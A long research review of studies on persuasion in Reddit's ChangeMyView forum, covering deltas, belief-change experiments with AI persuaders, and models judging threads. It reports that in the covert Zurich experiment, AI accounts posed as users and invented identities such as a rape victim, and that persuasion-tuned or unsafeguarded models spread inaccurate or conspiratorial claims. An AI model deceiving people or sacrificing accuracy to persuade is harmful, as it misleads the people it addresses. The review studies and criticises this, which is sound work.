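The experiment provides a separate check on the shortcut explanation. Among people with at least 100 deltas, those who wrote the longest replies lost 6.45 points more from having their total hidden than those who wrote the shortest. This fits the explanation, but the comparison includes only 72 people, split into four groups by reply length and then by whether their total was hidden. Manzoor et al. call it exploratory because they randomized who had a hidden total but not who wrote at length. They found no such pattern among people with 10–19 deltas.

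Older laboratory research gives a reason to expect likability to have less effect on CMV. In an experiment by Chaiken (1980), some students expected to discuss the topic of a message later, and others expected to discuss a different topic. The first group changed their opinions more when they read more arguments, whether or not the communicator was likable. The second group was influenced by the communicator's likability but not by the number of arguments. CMV posters resemble the first group because they have agreed to discuss their view with strangers.

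However, a delta total is more informative than likability. A busy poster who sees that a challenger has changed many people's minds might reasonably read that person's reply first or more carefully. The total would then help good arguments get attention rather than substitute for them. The experiment is only weak evidence about which of these happens. Posters countered fewer parts of comments by people with 40 or more deltas when they could see the total, which might mean that they examined those comments less closely. But the difference wasn't statistically significant, and a poster who read more carefully might also have found less to object to.

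## What a concession shows about belief and cause

When posters give a delta, they say that their view has changed and credit one reply with changing it. But the view may have changed very little, or something other than the argument in that reply may have changed it.

### Reversals, revisions and conceded points

*Change My View?* separates three outcomes that all earn a delta: posters may abandon their view, revise or qualify it, or acknowledge a good point without changing their mind. The poster who accepted that pop music serves a purpose but still didn't call hit artists good musicians revised their view. The study's data record only whether a delta followed, so they don't show how common each outcome is.

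Experiments that measure belief on a scale show how much the distinction can matter. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Belief fell by about 20%. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) describes their later attempt to find out why. The procedure resembles a CMV thread in that participants named a theory they believed, explained what convinced them, and then faced a challenger that answered those reasons. Unlike CMV posters, they also rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after.

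Of the 1,058 participants who commented on an AI that was free to use evidence, 55% lowered their rating at least a little. But in the standard version of the experiment, only 16.5% of those who began on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side. If everyone who lowered their rating had given a delta, most of the deltas would have come from people who hadn't crossed to the "false" side.

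A lower rating could also reflect doubt about the evidence rather than the theory, because the statement that participants rated often included their own evidence. To check, the researchers had some participants rate a statement that left the evidence out. Belief fell by 13.3 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version, so people were doubting the theory itself. Nobody has run a similar check on CMV, where conceding a point is enough for a delta.

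A delta is also a report of change, and people find such reports hard to give. Graham and Coppock (2021) found in *Asking About Attitude Change* that when surveys ask people how some information changed their attitude, they often report what the attitude is instead. For example, someone who never liked a politician may say that a scandal made them less likely to vote for him. According to the paper's *Errata*, answers to such questions get the direction of an effect wrong far more often than answers to questions about what people would think if they hadn't learned the information. CMV posters could make the same mistake by giving a delta for a point they would have accepted all along. The original post records what they thought beforehand, but it rarely covers every point a challenger might raise.

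Finally, a delta is public, and public statements can change when private beliefs don't. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 1,272 people write a mock social media post about a theory they were unsure of, before and after an AI argued for or against it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When the AI argued for it, that share rose by at most 9 points with any of the four models, although three of them substantially moved private belief in both directions. The difference remained among people whose private belief hadn't moved in the direction the AI argued. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they share publicly. If CMV posters are too, the forum's records won't show some who adopted a view they would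 rather not admit to.

### The reasons posters give

The explanation that comes with a delta should help, because it describes the change in the poster's own words. Atkinson and colleagues compared these explanations with the discussions that led to them. On average, 59.8% of the words in an explanation also appeared in the original post or the winning reply, while only 39.0% of the words in a winning reply had appeared in the post. The difference remained when the researchers excluded quotations and when they counted only content words.

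Part of the gap arises because an explanation can match words in two texts, which together average 517 words, while a reply can match only the post, which averages 299. Even so, the explanations average 80 words and draw heavily on the discussion, so most are probably more than a thank-you.

An explanation can be sincere and still be wrong about the cause. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't observe what produces their judgements, and offer a plausible reason instead. In their best-known example, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. A CMV poster may likewise credit an argument when the challenger's high delta total was the deciding factor. The explanation would repeat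 the challenger's words in either case, so the 59.8% figure can't show which happened. Atkinson and colleagues say they studied people's self-described reasons, not the factors that make arguments persuasive.

*Just the Facts* includes both people's explanations for changing their minds and an experiment that can partly check them. Participants whose belief had fallen mostly credited facts and logic that addressed their own claims. The experiment supports this explanation, since belief fell much less when the AI had to argue without facts or reasoning. But participants may have overlooked the influence of trust. Few of them mentioned the AI's trustworthiness or expertise, yet in three related experiments, the AI's effect was about 2 points larger for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. People who trust AI may differ in other ways, so trust might not be the cause. Still,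 people seem able to identify the main reason they changed their minds and may miss smaller influences.

### What happens afterwards

If a concession reflects a real change of belief, it might also affect what people do. Petruzzellis and colleagues followed about 29,000 people who had posted political or social views on CMV, nearly half of whom had given a delta. They tracked which of 51 political and social Reddit communities these people joined or left. Joining meant commenting in a community in the year after the CMV post but not in the year before, and leaving meant the reverse.

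Overall, people who had given a delta were no more likely to join or leave communities than people who hadn't. The exceptions were seven communities, most of them satirical, such as PoliticalHumor and LateStageCapitalism. Another was The_Donald, a community of Donald Trump's supporters, which they were about 20% more likely to leave. Otherwise, the communities they were more likely to leave tended to be ones they were also more likely to join. This makes it hard to connect the moves to a change of belief, because the researchers didn't check whether each person left communities that shared the view they had abandoned.

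They also trained a program to predict these moves from the text of the CMV post. Its average precision was 0.20, nearly as good as the 0.23 of a program that used the person's past activity in the communities. They take this as a sign that the topic of the concession is related to later behaviour. But they trained and tested the program only on people who had given deltas, and someone who posts about Trump may well join or leave a community about Trump without having changed their mind.

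Posting on CMV predicted later moves better than conceding there did. CMV posters had about 1.5 times the odds of changing communities compared with similar users of AskReddit, a general question forum. A growing interest in politics could lead someone both to post on CMV and to try new communities. Petruzzellis and colleagues say their results show an association, not a causal link.

A more direct test is to ask people about their beliefs again later. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, the fall in belief lasted at least two months. Political opinions seem to drift back faster. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that 36–42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

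The human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) are the nearest equivalent to CMV's challengers. They ranged from ordinary online workers to champion debaters, and tried to change participants' views on policy questions in text conversations. Among participants who responded again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from an initial 7.3 percentage points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Nobody later asks CMV posters whether they still hold their new view. Posters may keep it longer than paid participants would, because they chose the question and wrote down why they had changed their mind, but many deltas could mark a change that didn't last.

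There is also mixed evidence about whether a changed belief affects later ones. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), Costello, Rabb and colleagues had an AI argue against conspiracy theories in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump and after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Two months after the first experiment, those who had talked to the AI were less likely than others to think that the truth about a second attempt on Trump would stay hidden. A month after the second, the conversations had made no detectable difference to beliefs about a mass shooting at a church, although general conspiracy beliefs were about 3 points lower.

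### Who gets into the record

The records overrepresent people who are ready to change their minds. According to the forum's description, which Tan and colleagues quote, posters "accept that they may be wrong or want help changing their view". Someone who wants help may have partly changed their mind already, and will give the delta to whichever reply completes the change. Posters are also unusually active Reddit users. In Petruzzellis and colleagues' data, posters had taken part in an average of 107 communities, compared with 46 for AskReddit users. *Change My View?* adds that posters tend to be fluent in English, and that polarising political topics and non-Western issues are underrepresented.

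The forum's norms may also produce some deltas. Posters have promised to be open-minded, and one who concedes nothing after fifty polite replies may seem to have broken that promise. Giving a delta for a small point is an easy way to show good faith. A poster may also want to return a courtesy, which would help explain why conceding and building empathy had the best results in *Change My View?*

Other people drop out of the record. A poster who stops reading counts as unpersuaded, even if a later reply would have worked. Tan and colleagues had to leave out posters with deleted accounts, and Atkinson and colleagues ignored any exchange with a deleted post or comment. People may delete a post because it embarrasses them, perhaps after a reply showed them what was wrong with it, or because they disliked how others treated them. The missing cases could make the forum look more or less persuasive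 than it is.

Missing replies can distort comparisons too. The forum's rules forbid replies that consist of a single link with no real argument. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 surviving replies with links earned a concession, and that moderators deleted another 200 link-only replies that would all have failed. The success rate for replies with links would be 8.0% in the surviving record, but 6.7% if the deleted replies were included.

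People can be persuaded without having asked for it, though. The participants in *Just the Facts* signed up without knowing that the study was about conspiracy theories, and few left when they found out. In the 2026 experiments on policy questions, 24–34% of those who initially disagreed with a human persuader's position ended up agreeing with it, depending on the group of persuaders. On CMV, fewer than 4 in 100 root replies win a delta. Some participants in the experiments would have crossed the middle of the scale anyway. Participants were also paid to take part and could change their minds in private. The contrast suggests that the forum's low success rate is due to limited attention and the need to concede in public, as well as stubbornness.

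### How a useless link can look useful

Suppose that a forum has equal numbers of careful and careless replies. Of every 100 careful replies, 60 contain a link and 10 win. Of every 100 careless ones, 20 contain a link and 2 win. Links make no difference in either group. With 1,000 replies of each kind, the results would be:

| | With a link | Without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Careful replies | 60 of 600 win (10%) | 40 of 400 win (10%) |
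| Careless replies | 4 of 200 win (2%) | 16 of 800 win (2%) |
| All replies | 64 of 800 win (8.0%) | 56 of 1,200 win (4.7%) |

A researcher who can't tell careful replies from careless ones sees only the bottom row, where links seem to raise the success rate from 4.7% to 8.0%. The odds ratio is 1.78, larger than the 1.57 that *ARGUS* reported for storytelling. Here the confounder is care, which makes people more likely both to add a link and to win.

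Matched pairs don't solve this problem, because a careful reply and a careless one to the same post can use much the same words. In the example, 53% of winning replies contain a link, compared with 39% of losing ones, so links would still be more common in winners than in the losers paired with them. Adjusting for length would help if careful replies are longer, but a short careful reply would still look careless.

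An experiment avoids the problem by assigning links to replies at random. Half of the careful replies and half of the careless ones would then have a link, and replies with and without links would both win 6% of the time. The researcher wouldn't need to measure care or even think of it.

### Experiments that change the message

Researchers have run a few experiments on the forum itself by hiding delta totals and posting AI-written replies. The largest tests of what a message should contain took place elsewhere and used AI systems as the persuaders, because a researcher can tell an AI exactly how to argue. The first experiment in *Just the Facts* changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

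| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard: the AI argues with facts and reasons | 10.9 |
| The AI is told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI is told to be as brief as it can while still persuading | 13.8 |
| Participants know it will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants are told that the exchange is a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI must persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

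Only the last version was clearly worse than the standard one. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so the other changes may have had smaller effects. The last version also removed several things at once, including facts, sources and logical argument, so the result doesn't show which mattered most.

The political experiments also suggest that information persuades people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain talk to one of 19 language models, and randomly chose which of eight strategies the model would use. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies that produced more checkable claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim.

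These results support the forum's most consistent finding, that arguments with concrete material do better. They also make it more likely that the new words and links in winning replies reflect useful content, although neither experiment tested links separately. A few facts may be enough if they answer the person's actual reasons. When Costello, Rabb and colleagues ran their experiments just after the two shootings, few facts were available, especially about the attack on Trump. In conversations about that attack, the AI relied less on evidence and more on questions and on advice to be cautious while so little was known. It still lowered belief by about 7 points compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, and by 5.6 points compared with a list of the known facts. Its approach resembles that of the winning CMV comments that pointed out a gap in the poster's reasoning.

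The evidence on length is mixed. In *Just the Facts*, an AI that wrote about half as many words (588 per conversation instead of 1,226) persuaded at least as well, which suggests that length itself isn't what persuades people. But when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited an AI to about 55 words per message instead of 294, and slowed it to human speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points. It also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, whereas the briefer AI in *Just the Facts* still made about 18. Cutting words may do little harm until it also removes information the reader needs. CMV replies are short by comparison, so extra length there may often mean another reason or example.

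Back-and-forth seems to help a little. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, a single message tailored to the participant's belief had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. Part of the association between back-and-forth and deltas may therefore be causal, but a good root reply can produce most of the persuasive effect by itself.

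In the experiments with AI, building rapport mattered less than the forum's records would suggest. In *Just the Facts*, the AI that was told only to inform did much less to validate people's feelings or find common ground, but was about as persuasive as the standard version. In the political experiments, simply telling the model to be persuasive worked better than moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, or deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and sharing experiences. These AI systems were presumably polite throughout, so the experiments don't show that rudeness is harmless. But they raise the possibility that conceding and showing empathy win deltas without changing beliefs much.

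They don't support using stories as a substitute for evidence either. The AI that had to argue without facts used many more stories and analogies, and it persuaded people least. This doesn't rule out the association between stories and deltas in *ARGUS*, because nobody tested whether adding a story to a factual argument makes it more persuasive.

As on the forum, practice had no clear benefit. After eight hours with a coaching tool, 43 elite debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by one percentage point, which could easily be chance. However, they made only 1.6 more claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points per claim would have added about half a point, too little for the study to detect.

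### Persuasion without accuracy

Even if facts persuade people, persuasion may not favour the truth. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the AI conversations in their study and found that 81% were more accurate than not, but the changes that made the AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. When a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

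Training had a similar effect. The researchers built a program to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would be most persuasive, and had open-source models send that one. This raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. With the combinations of model, instructions and training that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the AI made 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. Across all conditions, it averaged fewer than 6 claims, with 16% inaccurate.

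The false claims don't seem to have made these systems persuasive. Telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. A system that produces as many relevant claims as possible may simply make more mistakes. Readers don't notice these mistakes. In the 2026 experiments on policy questions, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the reader's sense that the persuader had lied.

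An AI can argue people into a false belief about as well as out of one. In the first experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards discussed conspiracy theories with people who were unsure about them. Belief fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued in favour, a difference that could be due to chance. By the researchers' check, 91% of the theories that participants named across the experiments were false. Accurate arguments produced very large changes more often, moving 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those whom the AI encouraged to believe.

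Telling the ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its ability to promote conspiracies by about two-thirds and barely affected its ability to argue against them. In some conversations it argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect, even though few of its claims were false, because it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. So checking that each of a challenger's claims is true would not be enough to show that a poster had good reason to concede.

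Correcting the AI's false claims lowered belief by 19 points in the first experiment, to below its starting level. CMV has no equivalent step. Because nobody may start a line of discussion by agreeing with the poster, a challenger's false claim goes uncorrected unless the poster checks it or someone objects further down the thread.

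## Language models as arguers and as judges of the same threads

Most people who argued with an AI in the experiments above knew they were in a study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran an experiment on CMV without telling anyone on the forum. OpenAI has used CMV posts to measure how persuasive its models are, with outside raters instead of the original posters judging the replies. Other researchers have had language models read old threads and predict which replies won, which tests whether a model's judgments depend on the same things that persuade people.

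### The Zurich experiment

The Zurich researchers, who asked to remain anonymous, described their results in a preliminary paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They used accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users to reply to 1,061 posts. They skipped posts that required knowledge of events after December 2023, which the models might have lacked, and assigned the rest at random to three conditions.

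In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. Both conditions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In the "community aligned" condition, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o further trained on comments that had won deltas.

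For each post, the system wrote 16 drafts, and a language model compared them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning draft for harmful content, and it was posted after a random delay of around 15 minutes.

| | Replies that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human replies | 2.7% | 2–3% |

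The researchers assigned posts to the three AI conditions at random, so differences between those conditions are much better evidence of cause than anything in the forum's ordinary records. Giving the AI information about the poster made no detectable difference, but with about 160 posts in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of several percentage points.

The model trained on winning replies did about half as well as the others, a gap slightly too large to attribute to chance. Winning and losing replies on CMV are so similar that the 2016 features can distinguish them only about 65% of the time. A model trained only on winning replies can't learn how they differ from losing ones, so it will mostly learn how people on CMV write. The training may therefore have replaced the models' usual way of arguing with the forum's, which persuades less often. But the conditions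 also differed in which models wrote the drafts, so the training may not be the whole explanation.

### The comparison with people

The comparison with human replies wasn't randomised, and several things favoured the AI. The 2.7% covers every root reply by a person, including hasty ones. The AI's median comment was 226 words long, close to the average for winning human replies in Zamani and colleagues' recent threads, while the forum's median comment is 59 words. The AI also replied early, but the researchers report that their results held up when they adjusted for timing, and the advantage of replying early is too small to explain a gap of 14 points.

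A more serious problem is that the results cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the researchers dropped those that were later deleted. Posters who deleted their posts after losing interest, or whose posts moderators removed because they never replied, were unlikely to give anyone a delta. Dropping these posts raises the AI's success rate, and it is unclear from the paper whether the human rate also excludes deleted posts. But the deletions can't explain the whole gap. The AI earned about 70 deltas across the three conditions, so even if none of the dropped posts had produced one, it would have succeeded on 6.6% of all 1,061 posts, more than twice the human rate.

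Because each reply was chosen as the best of 16 drafts, the result measures the whole system rather than a typical model reply. This fairly tests what someone could do with these models, but few people on CMV write 16 replies and post one. The selection may have helped less than it seems, because language models are poor at guessing which reply a poster will find convincing.

The AI could also claim any experience that suited the argument. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 comments that the moderators later released from the experiment, and found that the AI claimed a social or professional identity or a personal experience in 42.9% of them. Most human challengers presumably argue from their own experience, though they can lie too. Na and DeDeo found that personal comments win more often than average, so invented experiences may have helped the AI. Jaidka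 and Ahmed studied only the text of the comments, not which ones won, so their analysis can't show how much the inventions helped.

Other features of the comparison favoured people. The researchers credited a human reply with a delta awarded anywhere in the discussion below it. People also choose which posts to answer, while the AI replied to whatever post it was given. The AI's accounts had little reputation to help them, with publicly reported totals of 6 to 12 deltas each.

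The researchers also compared the AI with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment, which excludes casual visitors. The generic condition did better than 98.7% of them, and better than 96.5% of the "experts" among them, who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. The community-aligned condition beat only 75.4% of the experts. This is the best evidence that the AI was unusually persuasive, although the experts' records include the posts that the AI skipped. If disputes about recent news are harder to win, skipping them would have helped the AI. A better test would assign each post at random to an AI or to a skilled human challenger.

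### Objections and consequences

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the AI had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. CMV's rules forbid AI-generated comments, and the posters had not agreed to take part in an experiment or to have a model guess their ethnicity and politics.

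Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried that people on the forum might stop arguing in good faith if they suspected they were talking to bots.

The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but defended the study, arguing that people on CMV ask for arguments against their views, that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible, and that the question was important enough to justify it. They also pointed out that they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful, though a false claim to have survived rape evidently passed this check.

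The need for secrecy is a better argument, but it explains only why the researchers couldn't warn individual posters. They could have asked the moderators, who have helped with other studies and had agreed to let Manzoor et al. hide delta totals. The moderators might well have refused, but that is hardly a reason not to ask.

The university's ethics committee had approved the study. After the moderators complained, a faculty ethics commission investigated and gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The university declined to block publication because it judged the findings important and the risk of harm minimal. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts. By the end of April, the public link to the preliminary paper no longer worked. The university's committee then moved to a stricter review process,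 according to a later Retraction Watch headline that Jaidka and Ahmed cite.

### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's test avoided these problems because no AI posted on the forum. The *o3 mini system card* (2025), a safety report published with o3-mini, describes the procedure. OpenAI took existing CMV posts with persuasive human replies and had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators then read a post with one reply, from either a person or a model, and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 ratings.

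The result is a percentile, the chance that a randomly chosen model reply is rated higher than a randomly chosen human one. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between about 80 and 90. An earlier OpenAI report gave the same range for o1-preview and o1-mini. The older ChatGPT-3.5 had scored 38, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*.

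That headline overstates the result, because the test compared replies, not users. A score of 82 means a model's reply would be rated higher than a human reply in 82% of comparisons. The evaluators also didn't hold the opinions in question, so the test measures how persuasive a reply looks to an onlooker.

OpenAI used the test to judge how dangerous its models were. It rated o3-mini a medium risk for persuasion because the model argued about as well as people do but wasn't clearly superhuman, which OpenAI took to mean well above the 95th percentile. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy behind these ratings, and planned to handle it through usage rules and misuse investigations instead.

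A smaller comparison shows how much onlookers' ratings depend on the set-up. In *I understand your perspective*, crowdworkers read 100 CMV posts, each with a human reply that had won a delta and a reply by GPT-3.5-turbo. In 83% of cases, they judged the model's reply more likely to change the poster's view, although a model of the same generation had scored 38 on OpenAI's test.

The two tests differed in the prompts, the raters and the human replies, and only the crowdworkers saw two replies side by side. The crowdworkers may also have chosen the reply they agreed with. Agreement could have affected the choice on 42 posts, and on 37 of these they chose the reply they agreed with. Whatever the reason, a high rating from onlookers is poor evidence that a reply would win more deltas.

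### How model-written replies differ

The same study compared winning human comments with replies by three older models (GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B), looking for the social functions that Monti and colleagues had detected in human comments. Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust, often in an opening line like the one in the study's title, while trust was one of the rarest functions in the winning comments. The models were less likely to convey knowledge or similarity, the two functions most strongly associated with deltas, but onlookers still preferred their replies.

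Jaidka and Ahmed had Llama 3.3 label the AI-written Zurich comments. It found that 74.8% appealed to an outside source, such as a law or a study, and 64.7% to first-hand experience, while only 3.9% mentioned formal credentials. In earlier studies, most human comments on CMV made no claim to authority. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the AI reversed the usual human pattern "on every dimension", including by being more adversarial.

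The evidence for this is uneven. Jaidka and Ahmed didn't compare the AI with people in the same threads, and a comment of 226 words has more room to cite something than a typical human comment. They found that 93.3% of the AI's comments disagreed with the poster or corrected them, but that is close to what the forum requires, since a root reply must dispute some part of the view or ask a question. Most of the comments (72.6%) also conceded something or partly agreed. They would need to compare the AI's comments with human root replies to show that it was more combative than people.

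Jaidka and Ahmed also looked for passages that could exploit mental shortcuts. The most common kind, found in 43.8% of comments, used a vivid example to suggest that something is frequent. Two human raters agreed closely with these labels, but Jaidka and Ahmed had revised their instructions using the same examples, so they treat the agreement as an upper limit. Without a human comparison, it's hard to know whether this pattern is peculiar to the AI, especially since concrete examples are also common in winning human replies.

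Language models argued too differently in these two studies to support a single description of how they argue. The older models mostly offered reassurance, while the Zurich system cited sources and told stories. The studies used different models, and the Zurich comments had also been selected in a tournament judged by another model, so they reflect that model's preferences.

### Models in the poster's place

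That judge's preferences matter only if models are persuaded by the same things as people. Chen and colleagues tested this with 3,016 root replies that had won a delta without any further exchange, each paired with a random losing reply to the same post. Eight models read the replies one at a time. Each model played the original poster and decided whether the reply had changed its view.

They measured agreement with the real posters using Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

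κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Half the replies in this test had won, so random answers would match the posters' verdicts 50% of the time, regardless of how many were yes. The best model, GPT-5.5, matched them 58.9% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.589 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.178. The worst, GPT-4o-mini, had a kappa of 0.079, or about 54% agreement.

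The models also made different kinds of mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite conceded to 84% of the winning replies but also to 75% of the losing ones, while GLM-4.7 conceded to only 38% of the winning replies and 27% of the losing ones. Even so, the models agreed with one another more than with the posters, with kappas between 0.19 and 0.55.

How readily a model concedes depends heavily on the prompt. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, all eight became harder to persuade. Gemini had conceded to about 80% of all replies, but as an observer it predicted a concession for about 20%, and its accuracy hardly changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model addressed directly tends to go along with whoever is arguing with it. A simulation of public opinion built on such a model could make people look gullible or stubborn depending on how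 the researcher phrased the question.

Some of the disagreement comes from the design of the comparison. The models had no information about the poster beyond the post. Their instructions specified a "substantial adjustment" of the original view, while CMV posters may give a delta for a small one. Some losing replies may have lost only because the poster never read them, and others may have won the poster over later in the exchange. Nobody gave the same task to human onlookers, who might not have done much better. Still, the result shows that a model's judgment can't substitute for the poster's own.

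### What moves people and what moves models

Chen and colleagues also estimated which features of a reply went with success, once for the posters' decisions and once for the models'.

| Feature of the reply | Odds ratio, people | Odds ratio, models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Contains a link | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Words not in the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definitive wording ("certainly", "nothing") | 1.07 | 1.01 (may be chance) |
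| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06 (may be chance) | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 (may be chance) | 0.90 |

Longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models. The clearest difference was that replies using words the poster hadn't used did better with people and worse with models, and neither result is likely to be chance. If new words usually carry new information, the models marked replies down for one of the things that seem to change people's minds. Alternatively, they may have treated replies that stayed close to the post's wording as more direct answers.

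The other differences are less certain. Definitive wording was associated with success only among people, but the two odds ratios are close, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gap could be due to chance. The same is true of formatting, which the paper's abstract says models favour, although the odds ratio for people is slightly higher. The models' result was statistically significant and the people's just missed significance, which is unsurprising because the eight models supplied eight times as many judgements.

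The paper also compares features of the original post, but its design makes that comparison misleading. Every post contributed equal numbers of winning and losing replies, so nothing about the post could by itself predict what the posters did, whereas the models could concede to both replies or to neither. The models conceded more often when the post used "I" and "my" a lot, which the paper treats as a departure from human behaviour. But Tan and colleagues found that posters who use "I" more are slightly readier to concede, so the models may have followed a real pattern that this sample cannot show.

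Emotional appeals also seemed to work better on the posters than on the models. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42% of the posters but only 24% of the models on average. Only about 60 replies, or about 1% of the total, were of this kind, so the human figure could easily be off by ten points or more.

### Predicting which reply won

Choosing between two replies is easier than judging one alone, because the model doesn't have to estimate how stubborn the poster is. Models that simply give an answer still do poorly. Arnaudo and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini choose between the replies in the 800 matched pairs they kept from the 2016 test. It picked the winner in 56.9% of pairs, compared with 59.3% for always choosing the longer reply and 63.8% for the 2016 features. The gap between the model and the length rule is within the margin of error, but the model gained no advantage over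 that rule from reading the arguments.

Language models seem to be more useful for describing replies than for picking winners. The same model scored each reply on the 29 traits Arnaudo and colleagues had found, and a simple statistical model learned from past deltas how much weight to give each trait. This raised accuracy to 62.6%. The language model's scores captured relevant differences between the replies, but its own picks didn't give those differences the weight that posters do.

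*A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (Hoang, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach and reports much better results. Three older models were right 57%, 62% and 65% of the time when they chose the winner directly. The researchers then had each model rate both replies on eight qualities, such as how interesting, truthful or shareable they were, and trained a classifier on the ratings. Accuracy rose to 73% with two of the models and to 82% with the third, Gemma 2 9B.

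An accuracy of 82% would be far higher than any other result from these pairs, and there is reason to doubt it. The prompt showed the model both replies, labelled as the first and second comment, and the paper doesn't mention shuffling them. Language models often rate a text differently depending on whether it comes first or second. If the winning reply usually came first, the classifier could have learned to tell from the ratings which reply was in that position. Gemma 2 was also the worst of the three models at choosing the winner directly, so its ratings are unlikely to be the best guide to persuasiveness.

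If the ratings are sound, truthfulness was consistently among the least useful qualities for predicting a delta. Hoang and colleagues suggest that this may be because CMV replies don't vary much in accuracy. The models also rated how true a reply seemed without checking anything, so the result is weak evidence about whether accurate replies win more often.

### Threads the models may remember

Another risk in all the tests on old threads is that the model's training data may have included the threads, along with the posters' deltas and DeltaBot's confirmations. The model could then name the winner from memory without judging the argument. The 2016 collection has been public for a decade, the threads have been online for longer, and Retraction Watch notes that OpenAI has an agreement with Reddit to train on its content.

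Arnaudo and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.4 mini had memorised the outcomes. They showed it 1,600 exchanges, half of which had won a delta, and asked whether each reply had changed the poster's view. They removed anything in the text that identified the forum. One version of the prompt didn't name the source, and the other named r/ChangeMyView and explained what a delta was. Naming the forum should have helped the model recall any outcomes it had memorised, but it was right 53.6% of the time with both prompts.

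Without the forum's name, the model correctly judged 69% of the losing replies and 38% of the winning ones, because it usually answered no. With the name, it answered yes more often, so it identified more of the winning replies but also wrongly accepted more of the losing ones. The information that the exchange came from a forum where people change their minds seems to have made the model predict more concessions without helping it distinguish winning replies from losing ones.

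The name may not do much to help a model recall a thread, though. A model that had memorised the thread might recognise it from the post alone, and then both versions would benefit equally. But memory can't have improved the models' scores much. If a model has memorised the outcomes of some exchanges and guesses the rest, getting half of those right, an accuracy of 53.6% means that it has memorised about 7%. The same calculation for GPT-5.5 in Chen and colleagues' test gives about 18% at most. However, Arnaudo and colleagues checked only one fairly small model, and a larger one may have memorised more.

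Memory could matter more when a model writes the reply. In OpenAI's test, the models answered existing posts, and their training data may have included the arguments that had already won over those posters. A model could benefit from a winning reply without copying it. The Zurich experiment doesn't have this problem because its posts were new.

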